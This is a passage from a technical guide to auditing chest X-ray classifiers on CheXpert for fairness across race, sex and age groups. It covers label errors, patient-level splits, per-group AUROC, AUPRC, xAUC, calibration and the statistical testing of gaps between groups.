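| Wrong | Correct | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5, as both are really negative |
| Correct | Wrong | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5, as both are really positive |
| Wrong | Wrong | *ab* | 1 − true AUROC |

Multiplying each probability by the chance beside it and adding the four products gives

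measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) derives the same relation in a different notation. Label errors move the measured value towards 0.5, the value for guessing, and the size of the shift depends on *a* and *b* only through their sum.

Suppose the classifier works equally well for two groups, with a true AUROC of 0.90 in both. If *a* + *b* is 0.10 in one group and 0.20 in the other, the measured AUROCs are 0.86 and 0.82, and the audit will report a gap of 0.04 caused entirely by label errors. Label errors can also hide a real gap. A group with a true AUROC of 0.856 and an *a* + *b* of 0.10 would have a measured AUROC of 0.82, the same as the second group, whose true AUROC is 0.90.

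The error is systematic, so more test images don't reduce it. It also doesn't depend on how well the classifier was trained. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) points out that training on data with random label errors of this kind need not change the ROC curve, but evaluating the classifier on such data gives misleading results. In its example, a classifier of nuclear particles was much more accurate than the mislabelled test data had indicated.

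In this formula, *a* + *b* differs between groups when prevalence does, even if the labeler reads reports equally well for every group. Suppose the labeler recognizes 95% of true cases of cardiomegaly in every group and wrongly labels 5% of the other patients positive. Mottez and colleagues counted cardiomegaly in 18.3% of CheXpert images from Black patients and 11.5% of those from White patients. If these were the true rates, 19% of the positive labels would be wrong for Black patients and 29% for White patients, because false positives make up more of the positive labels when the condition is rarer. A classifier with a true AUROC of 0.90 in both groups would have a measured AUROC of 0.82 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients. The common claim that AUROC does not depend on prevalence is true only when the labels are correct.

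Zhang and colleagues' finding of no significant difference by ethnicity seems less reassuring because they checked only about 400 reports per ethnic group and could have missed a difference of 5 percentage points in *a*. At a true AUROC of 0.90, a difference of that size would by itself produce an AUROC gap of 0.02.

An auditor can solve the formula for the true AUROC, but the result is only a rough guide because label errors are not really random. Radiologists hedge about or leave out mild abnormalities more often than obvious ones, so the wrong labels cluster among images that are hard to classify. If the labeler marks the faintest effusions as negative, the measured AUROC may fall less than the formula predicts, or even rise. A classifier trained on the same labeler's output can also learn to repeat its systematic mistakes, which raises the measured AUROC.

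If the label errors are random, the measured AUROC cannot exceed 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, even for a perfect classifier. If 36% of No Finding labels are wrong, as in Zhang and colleagues' sample, the maximum is 0.82. A classifier with a higher AUROC on these labels would have to be predicting some of the labeler's mistakes.

### Which findings to audit

Published audits on CheXpert have chosen different findings. Glocker and colleagues concentrate on pleural effusion and No Finding. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* adds cardiomegaly and pneumothorax. Zhang and colleagues use No Finding, pneumothorax and fracture, while Lotfinia and colleagues test 13 findings and omit No Finding. Mottez and colleagues state an explicit rule for choosing findings. They keep a finding if the classifier's AUROC exceeds 0.70 and at least 10% of the images are positive, which leaves cardiomegaly,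 lung opacity, edema and pleural effusion.

The table gives Irvin and colleagues' figures for the main candidates. The last column is the F1 for detecting any mention of the finding by the radiologist, except for No Finding, where it is the F1 for the label itself.

| Finding | Positive studies | Uncertain studies | Labeler F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 40.3% | 5.0% | 0.996 |
| Edema | 26.1% | 6.2% | 0.993 |
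| Atelectasis | 15.6% | 15.7% | 0.998 |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0.973 |
| Pneumothorax | 9.2% | 1.4% | 1.000 |
| No Finding | 8.9% | None | 0.769 |
| Consolidation | 6.8% | 12.8% | 0.999 |
| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 8.3% | 0.992 |

Pleural effusion is the best starting point. It is common in every group, and relatively few of its labels are uncertain. Pneumothorax and cardiomegaly are also good choices. Pneumonia is medically important but a poor choice, because it has more than three uncertain labels for every positive one, so the result will depend mostly on how the auditor treats the uncertain labels.

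The auditor should include No Finding, even though it has the worst labels in the table, and check a sample of the reports in each group by hand. It is the label that matters most if a hospital uses the classifier to decide which patients need no further attention, and the best-known claims of unfairness concern it.

A minimum prevalence is sensible, but it should apply to the smallest group, not the whole dataset. In CheXpert, 4.1% of all images show a fracture, but only 2.4% of images from Black patients do. If the test set holds a sixth of the images, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, it has only about 49 fracture images from Black patients. A minimum AUROC is harder to defend because it excludes the findings on which the classifier does badly, where patients may be worst served. The audit should cover every finding that a product will report to doctors, however low its AUROC.

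The auditor should fix the list of findings before computing any results. With 14 labels and several ways to group patients, someone who chooses afterwards can usually find a combination that shows a large AUROC gap, or one that shows none.

### Why the expert-labelled sets are too small

CheXpert's 200 validation studies and 500 test studies have better labels. Radiologists labelled them from the images, so these labels are free of the labeler's errors. Each study comes from a different patient, which also avoids the problem of repeated images.

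The validation and test sets contain very few patients from the smaller groups. About 5% of CheXpert images come from Black patients. At that rate, the 500 test studies would include about 27 Black patients, of whom perhaps 9 have a pleural effusion. If the true AUROC for effusion in this group were 0.90, the standard error would be about 0.07, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.76 and 1. The validation set would have about 11 Black patients. Mottez and colleagues break down the test set by race and list 276 White and 51 Asian patients, but no Black group.

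Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compare Black and White patients on the 666 images of the CheXpert test set. They report that the rate of missed disease differed more between the two groups for a classifier than for radiologists. But if a twentieth of the images are from Black patients and a third of those show an effusion, the comparison for effusion includes only about a dozen images of effusions from Black patients, and each one missed raises their miss rate by about 8 percentage points.

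Combining a small expert-labelled set with unlabelled images can make fairness estimates more precise. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) does this for cardiomegaly, with 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 treated as unlabelled. The method reduced the variance of the estimated difference between men and women by 61% for sensitivity and 56% for FPR, which is about the effect of doubling the number of expert labels, or a little more. It would help with a comparison by sex, where both groups are large, but 27 Black patients would still be too few for a comparison by race.

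The main comparison by race therefore has to use labels derived from reports, but the expert-labelled studies are still useful as a check. If the classifier's overall AUROC for a finding is much higher on them than on the large test set, the report-derived labels are probably lowering the measured values, and small gaps between groups are less reliable.

### Splitting by patient

The auditor needs a large test set that was not used to train the classifier, and must divide CheXpert by patient to get one. X-rays of the same person show the same ribs, old scars and often the same pacemaker, so a network trained on one of them may identify the patient in a test image and repeat the answer it learned. Dividing the images at random would almost inevitably put some patients in both sets. If 60% of the images go to training and a patient with four X-rays has one in the test set, there is a 94% chance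 that at least one of the other three is in the training set. This leakage can also favour one group over another, because men in CheXpert have more images each than women.

Glocker and colleagues assign 76,205 images to training, 12,673 to validation and 38,240 to testing, and no patient appears in more than one part. They take both the sample and the split from Gichoya and colleagues, so the results of the two studies are directly comparable. The test set has 12,866 patients, and 897 of its images show an effusion in a Black patient, about a hundred times as many as one would expect in the expert-labelled set.

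A larger test share helps when the smallest group is the main concern. Glocker and colleagues set aside 30% of the patients and have 879 Black patients in the test set. Lotfinia and colleagues set aside just under a fifth of their images and have 515. A larger test share leaves a smaller training set, but this matters less when the auditor trains only the final layer or is testing a finished product.

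### Frontal and lateral images

Yang and colleagues count 191,014 frontal and 32,444 lateral (side) images in CheXpert. Zhang and colleagues use all of them, while Lotfinia and colleagues and Mottez and colleagues keep only the frontal ones. Using only frontal images makes the comparison cleaner, because lateral images show the chest quite differently and not every patient has one. If the product combines both views, the auditor should test it on whole studies. Irvin and colleagues' model, for example, takes the highest score among a study's images.

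Rafferty and Rajan go further and keep only posteroanterior images, in which the X-rays pass from the patient's back to the front. This and other selection steps leave just 14,180 CheXpert images. Hospitals usually take posteroanterior images of patients who can stand, and use the opposite direction for patients too ill to leave their beds. An audit limited to posteroanterior images would therefore test a classifier on few of the sickest patients. It is better to keep both kinds of frontal image and record the view of each, since the view can explain part of a gap between groups.

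### Encoders that have already seen the test images

A careful split prevents leakage only in the auditor's own training. Many classifiers now start from a public encoder pretrained on large collections of X-rays, often including CheXpert. RAD-DINO is one of these. Its developers published a list of the images they used, and Lotfinia and colleagues found all 29,318 of their CheXpert test images on it. Another encoder in their study, the DenseNet-121 from the TorchXRayVision library, was also trained on data that included CheXpert.

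RAD-DINO learned from the images without labels, so it may represent those patients unusually well but could not have memorized whether they had an effusion. The DenseNet-121 case is more serious because that network also learned from the labels. A network that has memorized the labels could score close to perfect in every group, which would hide a real gap between groups.

Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their analysis without the two encoders, and the models still showed no significant race difference in AUROC, so leakage did not produce that result. Mottez and colleagues first experimented with a TorchXRayVision network already trained on CheXpert, then trained a DenseNet-121 themselves so that they could control the split.

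Before using a public encoder, the auditor should look for a list of its pretraining images and compare it with the test set. The comparison should cover patients as well as files, because a different X-ray of the same person can also leak information. If there is no list but the developers name CheXpert as a source, it is safest to assume that the encoder was pretrained on the test images. The auditor can then repeat the audit with an encoder pretrained only on ordinary photographs, or test the classifier on X-rays from a hospital that contributed no data to its training.

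## Computing AUROC for each group, and why it is the usual measure

The auditor now runs the classifier on the test images and computes an AUROC for each finding in each group, using only that group's images.

### The calculation

Suppose a group has seven test images. The three with a pleural effusion score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four without one score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each image that shows an effusion with each image that doesn't gives 12 pairs. The image with a score of 0.9 scores higher than all four images without an effusion, the one with 0.7 scores higher than three of them, and the one with 0.4 scores higher than two. So 9 of the 12 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75. A tied pair counts as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

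AUROC is named for a second way to compute it, as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots sensitivity against FPR as the decision threshold falls.

| Threshold | FPR | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

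The curve goes up whenever the threshold reaches an image with an effusion and to the right whenever it reaches one without. Each step to the right adds a column 0.25 wide to the area under it. The four columns have heights of 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The two methods always give the same result, because the height of each column is the share of effusion images that score higher than one particular image without an effusion.

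Real groups have too many pairs to list. In the CheXpert test set of Glocker and colleagues, White patients have 12,152 images with an effusion and 17,692 without, which makes 215 million pairs. Software therefore sorts the scores from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks of the images with the finding. It then subtracts *n*(*n* + 1)/2, where *n* is the number of images with the finding, and divides by the number of pairs. In the example the ranks are 3, 5 and 7, which gives (15 − 6)/12 = 0.75 again.

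A group has an AUROC only if it includes images both with and without the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues include a group if it has at least 20 labelled test images and at least one of each kind. This minimum is very low, because a group with a single positive image can qualify, and its AUROC is then just the share of negative images that the classifier scores below that one image. The auditor should print the numbers of positive and negative images beside every AUROC so that readers can spot such cases.

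The AUROC for all patients together cannot replace the group values. In Glocker and colleagues' test set, pairs in which both images come from Black patients make up only 0.5% of the pairs used to compute the overall AUROC for pleural effusion.

### Summarising the groups

An audit of several findings in several groups produces dozens of AUROCs, which researchers have summarized in different ways. The table uses results from Glocker and colleagues, who evaluated a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert after resampling the test images so that the race groups matched in age and prevalence.

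| | White | Asian | Black | Group gap | Worst-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 0.87 | 0.875 | 0.87 | 0.005 | 0.87 |

The group gap is the most common summary. It can't be negative and doesn't show which group does worst, so Lotfinia and colleagues separately report the groups with the highest and lowest AUROC. Here, Black patients have the highest AUROC of any group for No Finding and the lowest for pleural effusion.

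The worst-group AUROC suits an auditor who cares about minimax fairness. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for their classifiers that gave the highest worst-group AUROC on validation data.

The last row of the table shows how averaging across findings can hide gaps between groups. The AUROC for Black patients is 0.02 above that for White patients on one finding and 0.02 below on the other, so the two groups have the same average. Averaging also shrinks the gap across all three groups to 0.005, although the gap is at least 0.02 for each finding. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* averages the AUROCs within each group in this way, and its main fairness measure is the highest average minus the lowest. This single number is convenient for comparing classifiers, but an audit should report the gap for each finding first.

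Another option is to subtract the overall AUROC from each group's, as *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* does. However, the overall AUROC is not an average of the group values, because it also counts pairs of patients from different groups, so every group can fall below it. In *CLARiTy* (2025), for example, one version of a chest X-ray classifier had an AUROC of 0.808, averaged over findings, on the test set of ChestX-ray14, a large public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was lower in every age group, at 0.749 for patients under 40, 0.805 for those aged 40 to 59, 0.795 for those aged 60 to 74 and 0.798 for the oldest. The likely reason is that the overall figure includes many easy pairs, such as a sick 75-year-old and a healthy 25-year-old, which a classifier can often rank correctly from signs of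 age alone.

For each finding, the auditor should report each group's AUROC, the gap between groups, and which group has the lowest AUROC. Averages and differences from the overall value can follow if there is room.

### Why auditors use it

Accuracy, the share of calls that are correct, works badly as an alternative to AUROC when a finding is uncommon. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports results for a cardiomegaly classifier trained on CheXpert Plus. The classifier was right about 88% of men's images and 87% of women's, but it detected only 48% of the enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women. About 12% of CheXpert studies have a positive label for cardiomegaly, so a program that called every image negative would also be right about 88% of the time. That program would have an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every image the same score, while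 the trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.86 for men and 0.85 for women.

Auditors also use AUROC because other studies commonly use it, which makes a new audit easy to compare with older ones. Irvin and colleagues used it in the original CheXpert paper, where their final model reached 0.97 for pleural effusion, 0.85 for atelectasis and at least 0.9 for the other three findings they tested. Zhang and colleagues call it the standard metric for chest X-ray classifiers.

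This comparison is only rough, though. Glocker and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.87 for pleural effusion, 0.10 lower than that of Irvin and colleagues' model. Irvin and colleagues combined the outputs of many saved versions of their network and tested whole studies against radiologists' labels, while Glocker and colleagues tested single images against labels derived from reports. Differences in method can therefore shift AUROC by several times the gaps an audit is meant to detect. Only results on the same test images with the same labels are closely comparable.

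A better reason is that AUROC needs no decision threshold. Zhang and colleagues point out that the right threshold depends heavily on the classifier's use and the clinician's preferences. A screening tool needs a low threshold, whereas a tool that interrupts a radiologist with urgent cases needs a high one. Most classifiers trained on CheXpert are research models with no agreed use, so any threshold the auditor picked would be arbitrary. The choice would also affect the audit's result. At the threshold Zhang and colleagues used for No Finding on MIMIC-CXR, their standard classifier had lower specificity but higher sensitivity for Black patients than for White patients, although the two groups' AUROCs did not differ significantly.

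The third reason is that AUROC does not change with prevalence alone. Suppose the group in the worked example had eight images without an effusion instead of four, with each of the original four scores occurring twice. There would be 24 pairs, 18 of them in the right order, and the AUROC would still be 0.75. This matters on CheXpert because prevalence differs between groups. In Glocker and colleagues' sample, 41% of images from White patients show an effusion, compared with 33% of images from Black patients.

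The word "alone" is important because groups that differ in prevalence often differ in other ways too. If patients in one group tend to reach hospital later, more of them may have an effusion, and their effusions may also be larger and easier to see, which would raise the group's AUROC. *CLARiTy* attributes its lower AUROC for patients under 40 to several diseases being less frequent at that age. But rarity by itself makes an AUROC less precise, not lower. It seems more likely that young patients' abnormalities are harder to detect or that the network was trained on too few of them.

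### The area under the precision-recall curve

Many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is another name for PPV, the share of positive calls that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. To compute the AUPRC, one sets the threshold at the score of each image that has the finding, calculates the precision at each threshold, and averages the results.

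In the worked example, a threshold of 0.9 gives one positive call, which is correct. A threshold of 0.7 gives three calls, two of them correct, and a threshold of 0.4 gives five, three of them correct. The AUPRC is the average of the three precisions, 1, 0.67 and 0.60, which is 0.76. If the group again has twice as many images without an effusion, the precisions become 1, 0.50 and 0.43, and the AUPRC falls to 0.64, even though the classifier separates sick from healthy patients exactly as well as before.

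AUPRCs are therefore hard to compare between groups or findings that differ in prevalence. Irvin and colleagues' model had an AUROC of at least 0.9 for consolidation but an AUPRC of 0.44, while for pleural effusion its AUROC was 0.97 and its AUPRC was 0.91. Much of the difference in AUPRC probably arises because effusions are about six times as common as consolidation in CheXpert.

F1, which also depends on precision, has the same weakness. Rafferty and Rajan found that their classifier had its lowest F1 in patients under 40 on CheXpert (0.436) and two other datasets, and linked this to the small number of young patients. But F1 also falls when a finding is rarer, even if sensitivity and FPR stay the same, so a low F1 in young patients is weak evidence that the classifier performs poorly on their images.

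In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the two measures differ in which mistakes they count most, and that researchers are wrong in their frequent claim that AUPRC is better when positive cases are rare. They found 424 papers that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

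They define a mistake as two images with neighbouring scores in the wrong order. The worked example has two such mistakes. In the first, an image without an effusion scores 0.8, just above one with an effusion at 0.7. In the second, the scores are 0.5 and 0.4. Correcting either mistake raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83. But correcting the higher-scoring one raises the AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.87, while correcting the lower-scoring one raises it only to 0.81.

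This can affect fairness when developers use AUPRC to choose between classifiers. A group with a higher prevalence usually has more images near the top of the ranking, so the corrections that raise AUPRC most tend to be in that group. McDermott and colleagues prove that the most valuable correction almost certainly lies entirely in the high-prevalence group as the other group's prevalence approaches zero. The proof assumes that the scores are perfectly calibrated in the low-prevalence group.

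They also tested the idea on simulated data, with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other. At each step, a program made 15 random changes to the ranking and kept the best. When it selected changes by AUROC, both groups' AUROCs rose. When it used AUPRC, the high-prevalence group improved and the other group's AUROC fell. On four real non-image datasets, the results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence, and the bias towards the high-prevalence group grew as the difference in prevalence increased.

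On CheXpert this bias is probably small for comparisons by race, because pleural effusion is only about 1.2 times as common in White patients as in Black patients, whereas the simulation used a ratio of five. The stronger objection to AUPRC in an audit is that it differs between groups even when the classifier separates their patients equally well. McDermott and colleagues do not object to reporting both measures, and they recommend AUPRC where false positives are very harmful and fairness between groups is not at issue. An auditor who reports AUPRC should give each group's prevalence beside it and not treat the difference between groups as a measure of unfairness.

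### What happens when one sex is missing from the training data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues used AUROC to find a real performance deficit in one group. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on ChestX-ray14 and varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease, so differences in prevalence could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of 48,568 images each and tested every network on men and women separately.

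Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and networks trained only on women did consistently worse on men than networks trained only on men. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the training images, its average AUROC across the diseases was also significantly lower than with an even split. But an even split was about as good for each sex as a training set made up entirely of that sex, with no significant difference in AUROC.

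The pattern also appeared on CheXpert, with 27,147 images per split, and in two other network designs. Each AUROC compares patients of the same sex, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the deficit. The networks were worse at telling sick from healthy patients of the sex that was rare or absent in their training data.

The 20 splits reuse the same images, so a test that treats them as independent experiments will find significant differences too easily. The consistency across diseases, datasets and networks is more convincing than any single p-value. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary CheXpert classifiers, because about 41% of the images there are of women. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between men and women on CheXpert in any of their 117 models.

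Later work confirmed that the make-up of the training data matters but found that it is only part of the explanation. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment on both datasets with training sets that were 0, 50 and 100% women. Some patients have dozens of X-rays and can dominate a result, so the team used only one image per patient. For some diseases, one sex had the higher AUROC whatever the training data contained. On ChestX-ray14, networks detected pneumothorax better in men even when trained only on women, while on CheXpert they detected it better in women.

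Anatomy does not easily explain this reversal. Breast tissue can obscure the lower lungs on a radiograph, and *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this makes women's images harder for radiologists to read too. But when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, performance fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. They also trained networks to detect pneumothorax on one dataset and tested them on the other, and large gaps between men and women appeared only when the test images came from ChestX-ray14. The gap therefore seems to come from something about those test images or their labels, although they could not identify what.

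One possible factor is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that on both datasets, classifiers were more likely to classify an image as negative for pneumothorax if it showed no drain. They performed poorly on patients who had an untreated pneumothorax or a drain but no pneumothorax. If drains are more common among the men with a pneumothorax in one dataset and among the women in another, the sex with the higher AUROC could differ between them.

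*CLARiTy* reports a difference between men and women of only 0.001 to 0.003 on ChestX-ray14, averaged over findings. On the same dataset, Weng and colleagues found that classifiers did better for men on some diseases and for women on others, so larger gaps in opposite directions could be cancelling out in that average.

The race gap in AUROC may be less sensitive than the sex gap to the mix of training images, though only one comparison is available. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some encoders on the usual mix of MIMIC-CXR patients and others on a subset with equal numbers from five racial and ethnic categories, and found no significant difference in the race gap. But both training sets included patients from every category, so this was a much milder test than training on one sex alone.

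### Comparing patients across groups

A group's AUROC only compares patients with others in the same group. Hospitals may instead use the scores to rank all patients together, for instance to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first. A healthy man's X-ray can then be read before a sick woman's.

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposes a measure for this situation called xAUC. For groups A and B, it is the chance that a random patient from A who has the condition scores higher than a random patient from B who doesn't. Swapping the groups gives a second xAUC, and the difference between the two shows which group's sick patients are more likely to score lower than healthy patients from the other group.

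Suppose group A has the seven images from the worked example, and group B has seven similar images that each score 0.15 lower. Both groups have an AUROC of 0.75, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. But group A's effusion images score higher than group B's images without an effusion in 11 of 12 pairs, an xAUC of 0.92. Group B's effusion images score higher than group A's images without an effusion in only 7 of 12 pairs, an xAUC of 0.58. The AUROC for all 14 images together is again 0.75, so neither the overall AUROC nor the group AUROCs show this gap.

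Kallus and Zhou found this pattern in real data. The score they built for heart disease risk from the Framingham study had an AUROC of 0.768 for both men and women. Men who went on to develop heart disease scored higher than women who didn't in 79.5% of pairs, but women who developed it scored higher than men who didn't in only 73.7%. They also trained a score on data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and its AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants than for white ones (0.737 against 0.701). Yet white defendants who committed a violent offence scored higher than Black defendants who did not reoffend in only 60.4% of pairs. With the races swapped, the figure was 81.3%.

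A difference in xAUC is not always unfair. If a condition is more common among men, a calibrated score will usually be higher for men on average, so healthy men will more often score above sick women. Kallus and Zhou accept that when prevalence differs, treating the xAUC difference as a problem assumes that patients in both groups should face similar risks of being ranked wrongly. They also show that rescaling one group's scores without changing their order can nearly remove the difference. On the Framingham data, this brought the two xAUCs to 0.761 and 0.758 and left each sex's own AUROC unchanged. But rescaled scores may no longer be calibrated, and the hospital would have to treat men's and women's scores differently.

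Computing xAUC on CheXpert takes little extra work, because the auditor runs the same software on the scores of one group's images with the finding and another group's images without it. xAUC belongs in the audit of any product that sorts a shared worklist. If a classifier only marks each image positive or negative, the error rates at the decision threshold matter more.

### Thresholds and calibration

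AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use. In a formula from McDermott and colleagues, AUROC is one minus the average FPR across thresholds set at the score of each image with the finding. In the worked example, the three FPRs are 0, 0.25 and 0.50, which average 0.25, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold low enough to catch the faintest effusion therefore counts as much as any other, even if it would send half the healthy patients for further tests.

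Two groups can thus have the same AUROC even if the classifier performs differently on them in the FPR range that matters. In another group of seven images, for example, the three with an effusion might have the first, second and sixth highest scores. They outscore 4, 4 and 1 of the four images without an effusion, so the AUROC is again 0.75. At a threshold strict enough to avoid all false alarms, the classifier would find two of the three effusions in this group but only one of three in the original group. To catch all three, it would raise three false alarms here and only two in the original group. Plotting each group's ROC curve will show whether the curves cross like this, and an auditor who knows roughly what FPR a hospital would tolerate can compare the groups' sensitivities at that FPR.

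AUROC also ignores calibration, since it depends only on the order of the scores. If a classifier's scores for women were all exactly half what they should be, the AUROC for women would not change, but a doctor who took a score of 0.2 at face value would underestimate the risk by half. Researchers therefore measure calibration separately. Zhang and colleagues report a calibration error for each group alongside its AUROC. Irvin and colleagues used the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each predicted probability and the true answer, but they give it only for all patients together. As a first check, the auditor can compare each group's average score with the share of its images that show the finding. If the average is 0.30 in a group where 40% of the images show an effusion, the classifier is underestimating the risk for that group.

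## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

On the test set of Glocker and colleagues, the classifier's AUROC for No Finding is 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian and Black patients. A different sample of patients from the same hospital would have given slightly different values, so a gap of 0.01 could appear even if the classifier worked equally well for all three groups. Before calling a gap real, the auditor has to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance alone.

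### How precise one group's AUROC is

The standard error of an AUROC measures how far the estimate typically lies from the value that an unlimited number of patients would give. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that needs only the AUROC *A*, the number of images with the label, *n*₁, and the number without it, *n*₀:

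SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

Here *Q*₁ is the chance that two random images with the label both score higher than one random image without it, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random image with the label scores higher than two random images without it. Their values depend on how the scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil assume negative exponential distributions, which give *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), and they found that other common distributions change the standard error very little.

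Black patients in the test set have 312 images labelled No Finding and 2,434 others, and the AUROC for this group is 0.88. So *Q*₁ is 0.786, *Q*₂ is 0.824 and *A*² is 0.774. The three terms in the square brackets come to 0.1, 3.5 and 120.3. Dividing their sum by the 759,408 pairs of images gives 0.000163. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.013. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUROC, from about 0.855 to 0.905.

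Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the third term, which after the division depends mainly on the 312 No Finding images. Adding thousands of images of sick Black patients would barely narrow the interval. For White patients, who have 2,509 No Finding images, the standard error is 0.005.

The formula usually gives a slightly wider interval than necessary. Glocker and colleagues redrew images at random and obtained a narrower interval for Black patients, from 0.87 to 0.90. But when the scores have an unusual distribution, the formula's interval can be too narrow. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also use an upper limit on the squared standard error, *A*(1 − *A*) divided by the smaller of *n*₁ and *n*₀, which holds for any continuous distribution. For Black patients, this limit gives a standard error of 0.018.

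The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier ranks ten images perfectly, the formula gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. DeLong's method, a common alternative that estimates the uncertainty directly from the scores, is unreliable for such groups too. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free Python toolbox for comparing a model's performance between groups, uses DeLong's method by default but switches to another when a group has 50 images or fewer or an AUROC of exactly 1.

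### Why the gap is above zero even for equal groups

The group gap is the highest group AUROC minus the lowest. It can't be negative, so sampling error makes it positive on average even when the classifier works equally well for every group. In that case, if the groups are the same size, the expected gap is about 1.13 times the standard error of one group's AUROC for two groups, 2.06 times for four and 2.85 times for eight.

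The standard errors also grow when an auditor divides the same test set into smaller groups. The table shows this for No Finding in Glocker and colleagues' test set, assuming the auditor splits the images at random into equal groups and each image is an independent case.

| Number of groups | Standard error in each group | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
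| 8 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.057 |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), Lum, Zhang and Bower showed that the problem affects six common or obvious ways to summarise differences between groups. They simulated 5,000 people, split them into between 5 and 150 groups, and compared the measured disparity with the true one. Every summary overstated the disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor who finds a larger gap across four race groups than between men and women therefore can't conclude that the classifier performs less equally by race than by sex.

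Lum and colleagues give an exact correction for one of the summaries, the variance of the group values. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors. The variance of the three AUROCs for No Finding (0.87, 0.88 and 0.88) is 0.00003, while the mean squared standard error is 0.00010. Subtracting gives a negative number, so the best estimate of the true variance is zero. The gap leads to the same conclusion, since it was only 0.010 and Lotfinia and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a gap of 0.017 on average at these group sizes.

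Redrawing the data many times (bootstrapping) and recording how the gap varies does not give a valid confidence interval for the gap, because redrawing adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the data. In a simulation by Lum and colleagues with 100 groups and no true differences, none of 1,000 such 95% intervals for the variance between groups included zero, the correct value. When they corrected for both rounds of error, more than 99% of the intervals included it.

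The same thing happens with real X-rays. One of Lotfinia and colleagues' classifiers for pneumothorax had a race gap in AUROC of 0.041 across two hospitals, with a bootstrap interval from 0.017 to 0.112. A proper test gave a corrected p value of 0.54, even though the interval seems to rule out equal performance. Bootstrap intervals work for one group's AUROC, or for the difference between two groups chosen in advance, which can be positive or negative.

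### Several images of one patient

Hanley and McNeil's formula treats every image as a separate case, but the 2,746 images of Black patients come from only 879 people. Images of the same person usually get similar scores, so three X-rays of one patient provide less information than one X-ray from each of three patients. If each patient's images were exact copies, the group would in effect contain 879 cases, and the standard error would be about 0.023 instead of 0.013. The true standard error is between these two values.

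Lotfinia and colleagues measured how repeated images of the same patient affect the race, sex, age and insurance gaps of 117 classifiers. When they took these repeats into account, the gap expected by chance was typically 1.18 times as large for AUROC and 2.10 times as large for FPR. The effect on FPR is probably larger because a healthy patient whose anatomy pushes the score above the threshold will get a false positive on image after image.

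The simplest solution is to keep one image per patient. Sutariya and Petersen did this on MIMIC-CXR, choosing an image with the most disease labels for each patient to reduce the risk of label errors. But keeping one image per patient on CheXpert would discard about two thirds of the test images, and choosing the one with the most labels makes the sample sicker than the hospital's usual patients. Another option is Obuchowski's 1997 formula, which widens the standard error to account for several results per patient. The Cleveland Clinic provides code for it, with instructions in *ROC analysis of clustered data with R*.

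### Patient resampling

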